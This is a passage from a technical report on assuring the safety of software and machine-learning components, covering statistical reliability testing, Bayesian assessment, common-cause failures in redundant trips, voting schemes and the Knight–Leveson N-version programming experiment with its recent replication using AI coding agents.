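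Faults in the voltage input caused the largest errors overall, followed by current and temperature. When bits were stuck at 0, the temperature data changed more than the other two inputs, but the temperature faults changed the estimates the least. The network evidently weights the three inputs differently, and engineers could not have predicted the faults' effect on the estimates from the input data alone.

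A simple range check would catch the reading of 1.6. But if one of the highest scale bits sticks at 0, the reading becomes almost zero, which is still within the permitted range. To detect that fault, the monitor would need to check whether the reading has stopped changing or compare it with another measurement. Skoglund and colleagues conclude that detecting such input faults is critical, but they leave the evaluation of the monitor to future work.

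In the experiment, Skoglund and colleagues report the size of the errors but not their direction. Only estimates that are too low lead to the hazard they consider most severe, so the results do not show how many of the 372 faults are dangerous. The network had also learned from just six discharge cycles, while the hazard arises during charging. The researchers believe that the results illustrate charging as well, but they did not test this.

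Fault injection is also an established method that carries over to learned components. It tests how a sound network responds to bad data. Learned components raise the new question of whether the network gives the right answer when the input data are good but the battery is older or colder than those in training. Skoglund and colleagues recognise this and call for checks on the quality of the training data and on its validity over time, but their experiment covers neither.

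### Can these processes replace the V-model?

Most activities in the V-model now have a counterpart. Data requirements replace a detailed specification, checks on the data correspond to design reviews, and a separate verification set serves as the test. Ullrich and colleagues see data-based assurance as a natural match for systems built from data. The new processes also expose mistakes in a similar way. A reviewer who compares the data with the requirements can notice that the data include no wheelchair users at night, just as a reviewer of the pressure trip can notice that ten readings take too long.

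A reviewer can tell less about the effect of a change to training data than about the effect of a change to program logic. If the trip waits for two readings instead of ten, it will respond sooner, and anyone can calculate by how much. If developers add 5,000 images of wheelchair users to the training data, the network will probably detect wheelchair users more often, but only a test can show whether it does.

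Another objection is that there is no record of what level of risk results from following these processes. The conventional methods have the same weakness, but they have been used for decades, and Werling and colleagues rely on that experience when they accept that the measures in ISO 26262 make software faults rare enough. ISO/PAS 8800, by contrast, has existed only since 2024. It also assumes that someone has already converted the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle into an error rate for the AI component. ISO 21448 is supposed to guide that conversion, but Werling and colleagues find its guidance vague for cases where the driver is no longer watching the road.

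BMW followed ISO/PAS 8800 when training its networks but estimated the risk with a separate statistical model of the system and its surroundings. Werling and colleagues report that the cars are performing within expected norms but give no figures, so outsiders cannot use the cars' performance to judge the process.

The processes are still useful despite this objection, because missing data and wrong labels cause failures and it would be careless not to look for them. But a developer who has followed ISO/PAS 8800 or AMLAS can claim only to have looked for these problems, not that the detector has reached a particular SIL.

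Learned components fail often enough for testers to count the failures, which is one advantage they have over conventional software. If a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000, a test with tens of thousands of labelled pedestrians will show it. The measured rate applies on the road only if the test images resemble what the car will meet there, and the National Academies warn that developers cannot fully check this before the car is in use.

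## What testing can show about failure rates

The pressure trip's target of at most 0.002 failures per demand covers the sensor, the program and the valve together. Engineers can calculate the sensor's and valve's shares from field data, but for the program the standards mainly specify a careful development process. According to Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 also recommends probabilistic testing, in which testers choose inputs at random as they would occur in service, and highly recommends it for validation at SIL 4. But DO-178C states that a software level does not imply a failure rate. The main obstacle to measuring a program's failure rate is the number of tests needed to show that it is low.

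### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a program fails on each demand with an unknown probability *p*, and the test demands are independent of one another and representative of real ones. The program then passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If some value of *p* would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time, testers who see one can reject that value with 95% confidence. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies

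$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system handles n demands without failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its probability of failure per demand is below 3/n. Thus 300 demands without failure support a probability below 1 in 100, and 3,000 support one below 1 in 1,000. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n.

Testing the trip against its limit of 0.002 takes 1,500 demands. Real demands come once in ten years, so waiting for them would take 15,000 years. On a test rig that simulates rising pressure, 1,500 tests of ten minutes each take about ten days. If the designers allow the program only a tenth of the 0.002 and leave the rest for the hardware, testers need 15,000 demands, which take about three and a half months.

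The same reasoning applies to hours of operation when a function works continuously. A program with λ failures per hour runs for *T* hours without failure with probability e^(−λT), so after *T* failure-free hours the 95% upper confidence limit on λ is about 3/T. Showing that the rate is below one failure in ten million hours, as SIL 3 requires, takes 30 million hours without failure, or about 3,400 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would need 3.4 years.

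An annex to IEC 61508 on ready-made software, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce, lists even higher figures. For SIL 2 it gives 3,000 demands or 30 million hours at 95% confidence. That is enough to place the failure rate below the lower limit of the SIL 2 band, and ten times what is needed to place it below the upper limit.

These figures assume that the trip never fails during testing. If it fails once and nobody changes the program, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and testers need roughly 2,370 demands instead of 1,500. In practice, the developers will correct the fault, which creates a different program, so testers have to start the count again.

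### The limit for very low failure rates

Two papers from 1993 are the original statements of this limit. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failure. For this observer, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

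After 1,000 good hours, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another million is about one in 1,000.

Knowing how a program was developed provides only limited assurance that it will reach its reliability target. Suppose a company has used the same process for ten earlier systems, and all ten reached their targets. Someone with no prior opinion of the process should still see a one in twelve chance that the next system will miss its target. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this estimate optimistic, because new products differ from old ones and companies seldom know whether the old ones reached such targets.

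Finding and fixing faults during testing also brings diminishing returns, because the frequent faults turn up first. In one command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

The other paper, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers an aircraft system with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours. Testers running one copy of the system would wait an average of 1.1 million years for it to fail. If they ran 10,000 copies at the same time, they would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

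Butler and Finelli also show that testing time depends on how often a system receives inputs. A flight controller handles about ten inputs per second, so testing cannot run much faster than flying. If a system received only one input a day and testers could try each input in a tenth of a second, the 1.1 million years of testing would fall to 1.3 years. This is why testers can measure the failure rate of a trip system, which acts only occasionally, much more easily than that of a controller that works all the time.

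Targets like this can be reasonable even though nobody can confirm in advance that a system meets them. Littlewood and Strigini note that a system with a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour still has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

Later writers often credited Littlewood and Strigini with setting a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand on what testing can show. They reject this reading in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence that people can collect about it. Faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical, so the greater doubt may now be whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the results can recognise a failure.

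Statistical testing has worked in practice for modest targets. The software-based primary protection system of the British nuclear reactor Sizewell B had to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000, because a hard-wired secondary system and other protections backed it up. Littlewood and Strigini (2022) report in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* that statistical testing eventually demonstrated with high confidence that the system met this target.

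### What independent and representative mean

Daniels and Tudor object to statistical testing in general, and they give examples against its two assumptions. In one, a program adds 1 to a 16-bit counter on every run. It works 65,535 times and fails on the next run, when the counter returns to zero. In the other, a program cannot handle 29 February. A test started on 1 March 2016 would run for 35,040 hours without failure before the program failed on 29 February 2020.

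Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that both examples break the method's rules. A trial needs a defined starting state, a trigger and a definite outcome. If testers reset all memory before each trial, as some reactor shutdown devices do after each command, no counter can carry over to the next trial. If the date affects the result, it is an input, and a sample without a leap day does not represent that input.

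Ladkin is right that misuse does not refute a method, but testers have to know what the inputs are. His paper describes an experiment in the North Sea in which researchers jammed satellite navigation signals and a ship's radar stopped working. The manufacturer said that the radar did not use those signals, but one small component, bought from another company, used them for timing. Tests with the signals present would have missed this dependence, however many were run.

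Ladkin also describes a drawback of refusing statistics altogether. A company makes sensors whose software predates IEC 61508 and has not failed for decades. Under the standard's usual route, the company would have to rewrite the software for a new safety application, and the new software would have no operating record.

### Counting the errors of a learned component

A pedestrian detector fails often enough for testers to estimate its failure rate directly, so the zero-failure bound is of little use. If a detector misses 10 of 10,000 representative pedestrians, the best estimate of its miss rate is 0.1%, and the 95% upper limit is about 0.17%.

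Measured rates have been much higher on difficult images. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a report for the British nuclear regulator (ONR), gives results for four systems that follow pedestrians through videos of public places. The 5,919 test frames show 759 people a total of 182,326 times. The most accurate system missed 44,564 of these appearances, or 24%, and raised 7,880 false alarms. Many of the missed people were presumably small or partly hidden, and newer detectors may well do better, but one that missed a hundredth as many would still miss about one appearance in 400.

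In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) tested a more recent detector, YOLOv12, on a public collection of driving images and made a separate estimate for each combination of conditions, such as weather and lighting. For the detection of people, these estimates revealed weak spots and gaps in the data that a single overall rate had hidden.

The method also records the uncertainty about each situation. With two possible outcomes, the uncertainty after *r* observations is 2/(r + 2) in its usual setting, so it is 20% after 8 observations and 0.1% after 1,998. If the system cannot tell whether it is raining, it divides an observation between the rainy and dry situations according to their probabilities.

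Estimating the failure probability separately for each situation takes more data. Three conditions with two values each, such as rain or no rain, combine into eight situations. To support a claim that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000 in every situation, testers need 3,000 demands without failure in each, or 24,000 in total.

### From errors per image to dangerous failures per hour

The hourly SIL targets apply to dangerous failures of a complete function, while tests of detectors usually count errors per image or per object. These rates can differ greatly, as an example with invented figures shows. A car's camera takes ten images per second, or 36,000 per hour, and the detector misses a pedestrian in one image out of 1,000. The first two rows assume that a pedestrian is always in view.

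| Assumption | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| Every miss is dangerous | 36 |
| Only five misses in a row are dangerous, and misses are independent | 3.6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| A person missed once stays missed, and someone is in the car's path once in 100 hours | 10⁻⁵ |
| As in the previous row, but only one such miss in ten causes injury | 10⁻⁶ |

The same error rate per image thus gives results that differ by a factor of a trillion. The highest is far outside the SIL scale, and the lowest is better than SIL 4 requires.

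Correlation between images makes the largest difference. The second row assumes that the detector's errors are independent between images a tenth of a second apart, but those images show almost the same scene. The results in ONR's report suggest that the effect is large. The best system followed 22% of the people for less than a fifth of their time in view. If it had missed each appearance independently with a probability of 24%, this would have happened to only about one person in 40,000, even among people in view for just ten frames, and the average was 240 frames. The report's explanation is that a detector that misses someone in one image may keep missing the same person.

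Exposure is how often the car encounters situations where the detector's output matters. A test set may contain dozens of people in every image, while a car on a motorway may drive for weeks without anyone stepping in front of it. The consequence of a missed detection depends on the rest of the car and on chance, since the pedestrian may step back or the car may already be moving slowly enough to stop.

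The type of error also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. In their example, the monitor makes four errors in 50,000 decisions. Two are unnecessary interventions and two are missed dangers. An assessor whose log records only "four errors" can't tell whether all four were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad find that even cautious use of such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

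Someone must also decide what counts as an error. If the monitor brakes and no collision follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts simulate what would have happened without the braking, but the answer then depends on the simulation.

### Are these errors random or systematic?

Mattiuzzo and colleagues reject the view that software failures are purely systematic for most machine-learning methods. They conclude that an AI method in a safety function must reach the reliability that the function's SIL or performance level requires. In 2021, they saw a need to develop generally accepted methods for checking this.

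Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, writes that the techniques in IEC 61508 cannot handle software whose internal workings nobody can analyse. Statistical testing is the obvious alternative and could work in theory, but Ladkin notes that using statistics to evaluate safety-related software is controversial. The controversy includes a dispute over Daniels and Tudor's paper, which concerned conventional programs.

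The two sides partly answer different questions. One is what causes an error, and the other is whether a rate can describe the errors. By Bell's test, a network that no longer learns makes systematic errors, so a second copy would miss the same person. A rate can still describe these errors because nobody knows which image will come next. For the same reason, a rate can describe the errors of a conventional program with a fault.

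The objection about hidden counters is somewhat weaker for a network that judges each image separately, because it keeps nothing in memory from one image to the next and so starts every trial in the same state. The weak point is the sample, since successive images are alike and no one can list everything a camera might see. Using failure rates for learned components therefore seems reasonable, provided that nobody treats them like the failure rates of worn-out valves, where a second valve often works when the first has failed.

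### Conservative Bayesian inference

The zero-failure bound does not account for how carefully a team developed the program. Bayesian inference can include this. An assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. But hardly anyone can justify a complete prior.

According to ONR's report, conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a few beliefs rather than a full prior distribution. For example, the assessor might state 90% confidence that the failure probability is below a certain value. Infinitely many priors fit such a statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

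Suppose the trip's development records justify a confidence θ that its program fails on at most ε = 0.0002 of demands. The assessor wants to know how confident to be, after *n* tests without failure, that the probability is no higher than *b* = 0.002. The bleakest prior places all of θ exactly at ε. It places the rest just above *b*, where an inadequate program has the best chance of passing every test. Bayes' rule then gives

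$$\text{confidence} = \frac{\theta\,(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta\,(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)\,(1-b)^n}$$

About 415 tests raise the confidence to 95% if θ = 0.9, and about 1,630 if θ = 0.5. The zero-failure bound requires 1,500 tests regardless of the development process, but its 95% refers to the reliability of the testing procedure, not the probability that the claim is true.

Conservative Bayesian inference explicitly includes process evidence in the calculation and shows how much of a claim comes from testing and how much from prior belief. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends this approach to the worst-case probability that software will run without failure.

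The method can also allow for doubts about whether the tests are independent. If 1,500 tests of the trip consist of 15 pressure curves with 100 tiny variations of each, they may provide little more evidence than 15 tests, which can only support a claim that the failure probability is below about 0.2. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) analyses a nuclear protection system and finds that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

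In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) find that an assessor who starts with too little confidence should not bother testing, because even favourable results will eventually lower that confidence. In some cases, a run without failures supports less confidence than a run with a few failures. A plausible reason is that a perfect record may mean the tests were all alike.

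None of this establishes what the starting confidence should be. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what they could claim from following the practices for a SIL. If the 90% starting confidence for the trip is only a guess, the saving of more than 1,000 tests depends on that guess.

Prior confidence helps less with learned components. An assessor may reasonably believe that a short conventional program has no dangerous faults, but the National Academies state that perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect. Prior confidence in a detector has to come mostly from tests of that detector or similar ones, and it is only as good as the images in those tests.

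### New operating conditions and new versions

A program's failure rate depends on the environment in which it is used. Suppose a detector misses 5% of pedestrians on rainy nights and 0.1% at other times. If 2% of pedestrians appear on rainy nights, the overall miss rate is about 0.2%. In a city where 20% appear on rainy nights, the same detector, with the same weights, has a miss rate of about 1.1%, more than five times as high.

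With separate rates for each situation, engineers can recalculate the average for the new city, but not for conditions that the tests did not cover, such as snow. The National Academies similarly warn about networks trained on simulated images and about medical systems moved from a university hospital to one with different patients.

Daniels and Tudor list what must stay the same for a statistical claim to hold, including the software, the hardware and the way people use the system. If any of these changes, developers must restart the count unless they can justify keeping the old data, which is particularly hard for a retrained network.

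The testing needed can take longer than a version of the network stays in use. If a manufacturer retrains its network every three months, it needs 30 million hours without a dangerous failure for each version to show that the rate of such failures is below one in ten million hours. About 330,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, would take the full three months to collect those hours, and the next version would then replace the one they had tested. The manufacturer could run the network in shadow mode, in which it processes real images without controlling the car, but this would not reduce the number of hours needed.

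Salako and Muhammad point to two lines of research that could reduce this burden. In one, a manufacturer limits early risk by starting with a small deployment and expanding it as safe operation supports more confident predictions. The other applies evidence from an old version to a new one, assuming that the change was an improvement. For a retrained detector, that assumption needs support from new tests large enough to reveal whether the detector has become worse in some rare situation.

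## Protection against the faults that remain

In the 200,000-line system that Bishop studied, other measures limited the harm from any dangerous faults that remained. The third strategy is to plan such measures from the start. Designers assume that some mistakes will survive development and that parts will wear out, and they arrange the system so that neither hurts anyone.

### Self-tests that lead to a safe state

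A trip can check much of itself while it waits for a demand. The controller can write a pattern into its memory and read it back, reject sensor signals outside the valid range, and move the valve slightly to check that it is not stuck. A processor that has stopped cannot report its own failure, so designers often add a watchdog, a separate timer or processor that forces the safe state if the main one stops or misbehaves.

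The National Academies' *Safety Assurance Processes for Automotive Electronics* describes such checks in an electronic accelerator. Two sensors measure the position of the pedal, and at least one more measures the position of the throttle plate, which controls the engine's air supply. The main processor records a fault if the two pedal signals disagree or if the throttle position does not match them, and a watchdog processor checks the main one for errors. The system limits the engine's power, holds the engine at idle or cuts off the fuel, depending on how serious the fault is.

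In the pressure trip, moving the valve slightly each day revealed 90% of its faults and cut the chance that it was stuck from about 0.004 to 0.0005. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from faults that the self-tests miss.

If the controller closes the valve as soon as a self-test fails, the vessel is safe even during the repair. But the plant then stops for every detected fault and every false alarm. Lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU, 2007) count both kinds of stop as lost production, and that loss gives the owners a reason to make the checks less sensitive.

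Self-tests find only the kinds of fault they were designed to find. A memory test will confirm that the stored pressure limit is intact, even if it is the wrong limit. A thorough manual test can have the same weakness. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, give the example of a fire detector in the wrong place, which may pass every test and still not respond to a fire. PDS, a Norwegian method for calculating the reliability of safety systems, therefore adds a separate probability for failures that no test reveals.

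### A second channel

The plant can also install a second trip, with its own sensor, controller and valve on the same feed line. Either valve can stop the flow, so the pair can still stop it if one trip has failed. Engineers call this arrangement one-out-of-two, or 1oo2.

If each channel has hidden dangerous failures at a rate λ of one per million hours, and technicians test both channels every τ = 8,760 hours, a single channel's average probability of failing on demand is λτ/2, or about 0.0044.

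If the two channels fail independently, the chance that both have failed *t* hours after the last test is about (λt)². The average over the year is

$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} \approx \frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^{\tau} (\lambda t)^2\,dt = \frac{(\lambda\tau)^2}{3} \approx 0.000026$$

The pair would be about 170 times as dependable as the single channel. Squaring 0.0044 gives a lower figure, 0.000019, but Lundteigen and Rausand show in *Calculation of PFD using FTA* that this shortcut is too optimistic. The chance of having failed is highest for both channels at the same time, just before the yearly test.

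### Common cause failures

Real channels share more than their test dates. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) describe a common cause failure as a combination of a shared cause and a coupling mechanism in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*. If frost blocks the thin pipes that lead to both pressure sensors, the frost is the cause, and the coupling mechanism is that both pipes run through the same unheated cabinet. A technician can also couple the sensors by calibrating both with the same faulty gauge.

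The usual model for this has one parameter, β, the share of a channel's failures that also disable the other channel. It splits the failure rate into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a shared part, βλ. Seminar slides from NTNU (2016) give the formula for two valves in a 1oo2 arrangement:

$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} \approx \frac{\big((1-\beta)\lambda\tau\big)^2}{3} + \frac{\beta\lambda\tau}{2}$$

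With β at 5%, the independent part is 0.000023 and the shared part is 0.000219, for a total of about 0.00024. The shared part makes up about 90% of the total. Adding the second channel reduces the trip's failure probability by a factor of 18, instead of the 170 expected if the channels failed independently. The common cause failures put the pair in the SIL 3 band for per-demand targets rather than SIL 4.

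The shared part dominates because it is proportional to the small number λτ, whereas the independent part is proportional to its square. The two parts are equal when β is about 2λτ/3, which is 0.6% here. Above that value, common causes contribute more than coincidences between separate failures. Better valves still help because they reduce λ in both parts, but adding more valves of the same kind helps much less than the independent formula implies.

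Engineers long had little data on β outside the nuclear industry. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and discussed them with the people who operated the equipment. They found larger shares than the industry's data handbook had given:

| Equipment | Hidden dangerous failures | Of these, in common cause events | β in the 2013 handbook | β suggested in 2015 |
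|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 5% | 12% |
| Pressure relief valves | 148 | 32 | 5% | 11% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 5% | 20% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 7% | 15% |
| Pressure, level and similar sensors | 112 | 32 | 6% | 15% |

The suggested values are lower than the raw shares in the table, presumably because a cause that disables two valves somewhere on an installation often leaves at least one valve in any given pair working. With a β of 12%, the probability that the pair of trips fails would be about 0.00055, more than twice the figure for 5%.

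Installations varied widely around these averages. Some had no common cause events for certain equipment, and others had very many. Hauge and colleagues therefore provide checklists for adjusting β to a particular plant, covering design, surroundings, and operation and maintenance. After using them, a plant might decide to heat the cabinet or have different technicians maintain the two sensors.

The calculated probability is still an estimate. In *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2010) regard such results as a basis for comparing designs, not as true values. They warn that convenient assumptions can produce extremely good but unrealistic figures. Setting β to zero is one such assumption.

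### Voting

The disadvantage of the 1oo2 arrangement is that a false alarm in either channel stops the plant. If both channels have to agree before the valves close (2oo2), a single false alarm does nothing, but a single dangerous failure disables the protection. Many designers choose two-out-of-three voting (2oo3), in which any two channels can outvote the third.

These are the failure probabilities for the same channels. The 2oo2 figures follow a formula from the consultancy exida, and the arrangements of three channels use factors from the PDS method:

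| Arrangement | Does one false alarm stop the plant? | Failure probability if independent | With 5% common cause failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | yes | 0.0044 | 0.0044 |
| 2oo2 | no | 0.0088 | 0.0085 |
| 2oo3 | no | 0.000077 | 0.00051 |
| 1oo2 | yes | 0.000026 | 0.00024 |
| 1oo3 | yes | 0.00000017 | 0.00011 |

When any one channel can close a valve, going from two channels to three makes the trip only about twice as dependable, because some causes disable several channels at once. The PDS factors imply that half of the causes that disable two particular channels also disable the third. If failures were independent, the third channel would make the trip about 150 times as dependable.

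Two-out-of-three voting is somewhat less dependable than 1oo2, because it has three pairs of channels and the failure of any one pair defeats it. However, the plant keeps running when one channel gives a false alarm, and technicians can see which channel disagrees with the others. The part that counts the votes can also fail, so designers keep it very simple or duplicate it.

### Why copies of a program share its mistakes

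The formulas with β describe hardware well enough. But if both controllers run the same program, a mistake in it will affect both whenever they receive the same inputs in the same internal state. For such a mistake, β is effectively 100% and the second controller gives no protection, as happened on Ariane 5.

Copies of the same software can behave differently if their internal states differ slightly. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites records from Tandem computers, which ran two loosely coordinated copies of their software. The second copy survived 82% of software failures, because many of them occurred only in rare internal states. A slight difference in timing can therefore protect against a fault that depends on a rare sequence of events, but not against a wrong pressure limit in both copies.

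To protect against design faults in the first channel, the second channel needs a different design. In N-version programming, *N* teams write programs for the same task without consulting each other, the programs run in parallel, and the system uses the majority's answer. Early calculations of the benefit assumed that independently written programs would also fail independently.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

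*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of this assumption. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote the same program. It had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The decision depended on 15 conditions, most of them geometrical, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size.

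The students received 15 worked examples and instructions not to discuss the project with each other. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on the same million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of its 241 output values differed from that of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests.

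Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9% of the tests. The worst failed 9,656 times. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, and in two of those tests eight failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that repeats the calculation. The difference is far too large to be chance, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence for these programs.

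Some of the shared mistakes were in geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact mathematics but not with the computer's limited precision. Knight and Leveson had improved the specification after an earlier experiment, and neither mistake came from ambiguity in it. Programs from different universities also failed together, so a shared teacher cannot be the whole explanation.

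Different mistakes could still cause coincident failures. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson report that many of the faults involved seemed unrelated and were in different parts of the programs, but happened to affect the same difficult inputs.

Supporters of N-version programming objected that students had written the programs casually, and that stricter methods would have prevented most of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson answer that a NASA project had produced 20 programs using a method close to the one the critics recommended, and that its researchers reached the same conclusion about independence. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) conclude that small differences in how programmers work would do little to reduce correlated failures.

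The experiment covered one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson stress that their result may not extend to other programs. It is still strong evidence against assuming that programs fail independently, so anyone who multiplies their failure probabilities needs a reason to expect independence in that case.

### Why independent work does not produce independent failures

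Littlewood and colleagues explain the result with a simple model in which some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, a typical program has a 10% chance of failing on each of these, and no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails on one demand in 1,000. If two programs failed independently, they would both fail on one demand in a million. But on hard demands they both fail 10% × 10%, or 1%, of the time, which amounts to one in 10,000 of all demands, a hundred times as often as independence would predict.

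The programmers in this example never influenced each other. The correlation comes from the task. In general, for two programs A and B,

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P_A\,P_B + \text{cov}(A, B)$$

where the covariance is positive if both tend to fail on the same demands. The mathematics is the same as for the two trips that share a test date. In both cases, the chance of failure varies and the two channels share the variation, which makes the product of the averages too low.

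Designers should aim for a second program that is likely to fail on different demands from the first, because the covariance in the formula then shrinks and can even become negative. Giving the two teams different problems to solve is a better way to achieve this than putting them in separate buildings, which does little. For example, one channel could measure the pressure in the vessel and the other the amount of liquid that has flowed in. *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity*, by Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky, describes the common practice in nuclear plants of using diverse channels that each read and process plant data separately. Using different measurements can also give some protection against mistakes in the specification, which two programs written from the same document would share.

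### How much diversity helps without independence

Knight and Leveson's data show a considerable benefit from N-version programming, and they did not conclude that it is useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated the results for every group of three programs from the experiment. On average, a single program failed in about 0.0007 of the tests, and a group of three with majority voting failed in about 0.00004, which is 19 times less often. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the group would have failed more than 600 times less often than a single program.

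The gain from voting varies widely. In the NASA data, Littlewood and colleagues found that voting reduced the failure rate by a factor of about 2 in one simulated environment and 64 in another. They were responding to Les Hatton, who had argued in 1997 that three ordinary versions are more cost-effective than one very good version. His argument holds only if the benefit of voting grows as programs get better. It roughly did in Knight and Leveson's data, but in the NASA data the best programs gained among the least. There is therefore no general answer to whether several versions are more cost-effective than one.

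Programs have since become much cheaper to write. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents, which write and test programs on their own (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million further tests, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Programs written in different languages by different companies' models often failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

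Voting reduced failures here too, from an average of 387 per million tests for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one program failed 10,469 times, which was more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173, so most of the benefit of voting came from outvoting that program. Another 500 random acceptance tests would almost certainly have exposed it at much lower cost.

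The vote still has value, because developers don't know in advance whether their only program will be the bad one. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, calls diversity a protection against uncertainty, and Littlewood and colleagues compare it to insurance. This seems the most convincing argument for diversity. Two diverse channels in a trip are very probably better than two identical ones, but nobody can say by how much without measuring how often both fail.

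Airbus used diverse software in the flight controls of the A320, A330 and A340, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication is an important defence against wrong requirements. Both companies used more than one kind of processor in these systems.

### Protection by another technology

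The differences can extend beyond software. In a mechanical relief valve on the pressure vessel, a spring holds a disc shut. If the spring is set to 14 bar, pressure above that value lifts the disc and lets the contents escape to a safe place. The valve needs no sensor, program or electricity, so a programming mistake, a failed power supply or a computer virus cannot disable it.

Suppose the trip fails on 0.002 of demands and the relief valve on 0.01. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.00002 of demands. Independence is more plausible here than for two programs because the devices use very different technologies, but it is not guaranteed. A sticky product could block both the pipe to the sensor and the inlet of the relief valve. If engineers took the vessel's strength from an outdated drawing, they may have set both devices to act at too high a pressure. The relief valve must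 also release the contents at least as fast as the pump delivers them, so if the plant installs a larger pump, engineers must recalculate whether the valve is large enough.

Ladkin notes that the lifecycle in IEC 61508 has separate phases for safety-related systems in other technologies and for other ways of reducing risk, but that the standard contains no further guidance on how to carry them out. The other ways of reducing risk include measures with no safety function, such as limiting a car's speed so that its wheels do not work loose. A strong wall around the vessel could contain fragments, and a rule could keep people out of the area while the pump is running. These measures reduce the harm from a burst even if every device meant to prevent it has failed.

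A second layer also lets designers set a lower reliability target for the first. At Sizewell B, the hard-wired backup helped make the software's target low enough to demonstrate by testing.

### What protection needs in order to work

All these arrangements fail if nothing can detect the danger. The trip detects high pressure, but not that the vessel's wall has corroded and could now burst at 11 bar. A system can react only to quantities it measures or to faults with detectable effects, such as a disagreement between channels.

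The system must also have a safe state it can reach. Closing the feed valve is enough if the pump is the only thing raising the pressure. If a chemical reaction in the vessel is producing gas, the pressure will keep rising after the valve closes, and the plant needs a way to cool or empty the vessel.

The system must reach the safe state in time. The vessel bursts six seconds after the pump control fails, so an alarm that asks an operator to close a valve by hand would be too slow. The same alarm might be a good safeguard for a tank that takes an hour to overflow. Self-tests must also find faults in time. A daily test is enough for the trip, because a fault in the trip does no harm until a demand comes. An accelerator that sticks open creates the danger itself, so its electronics must detect the fault and react before the driver loses control.

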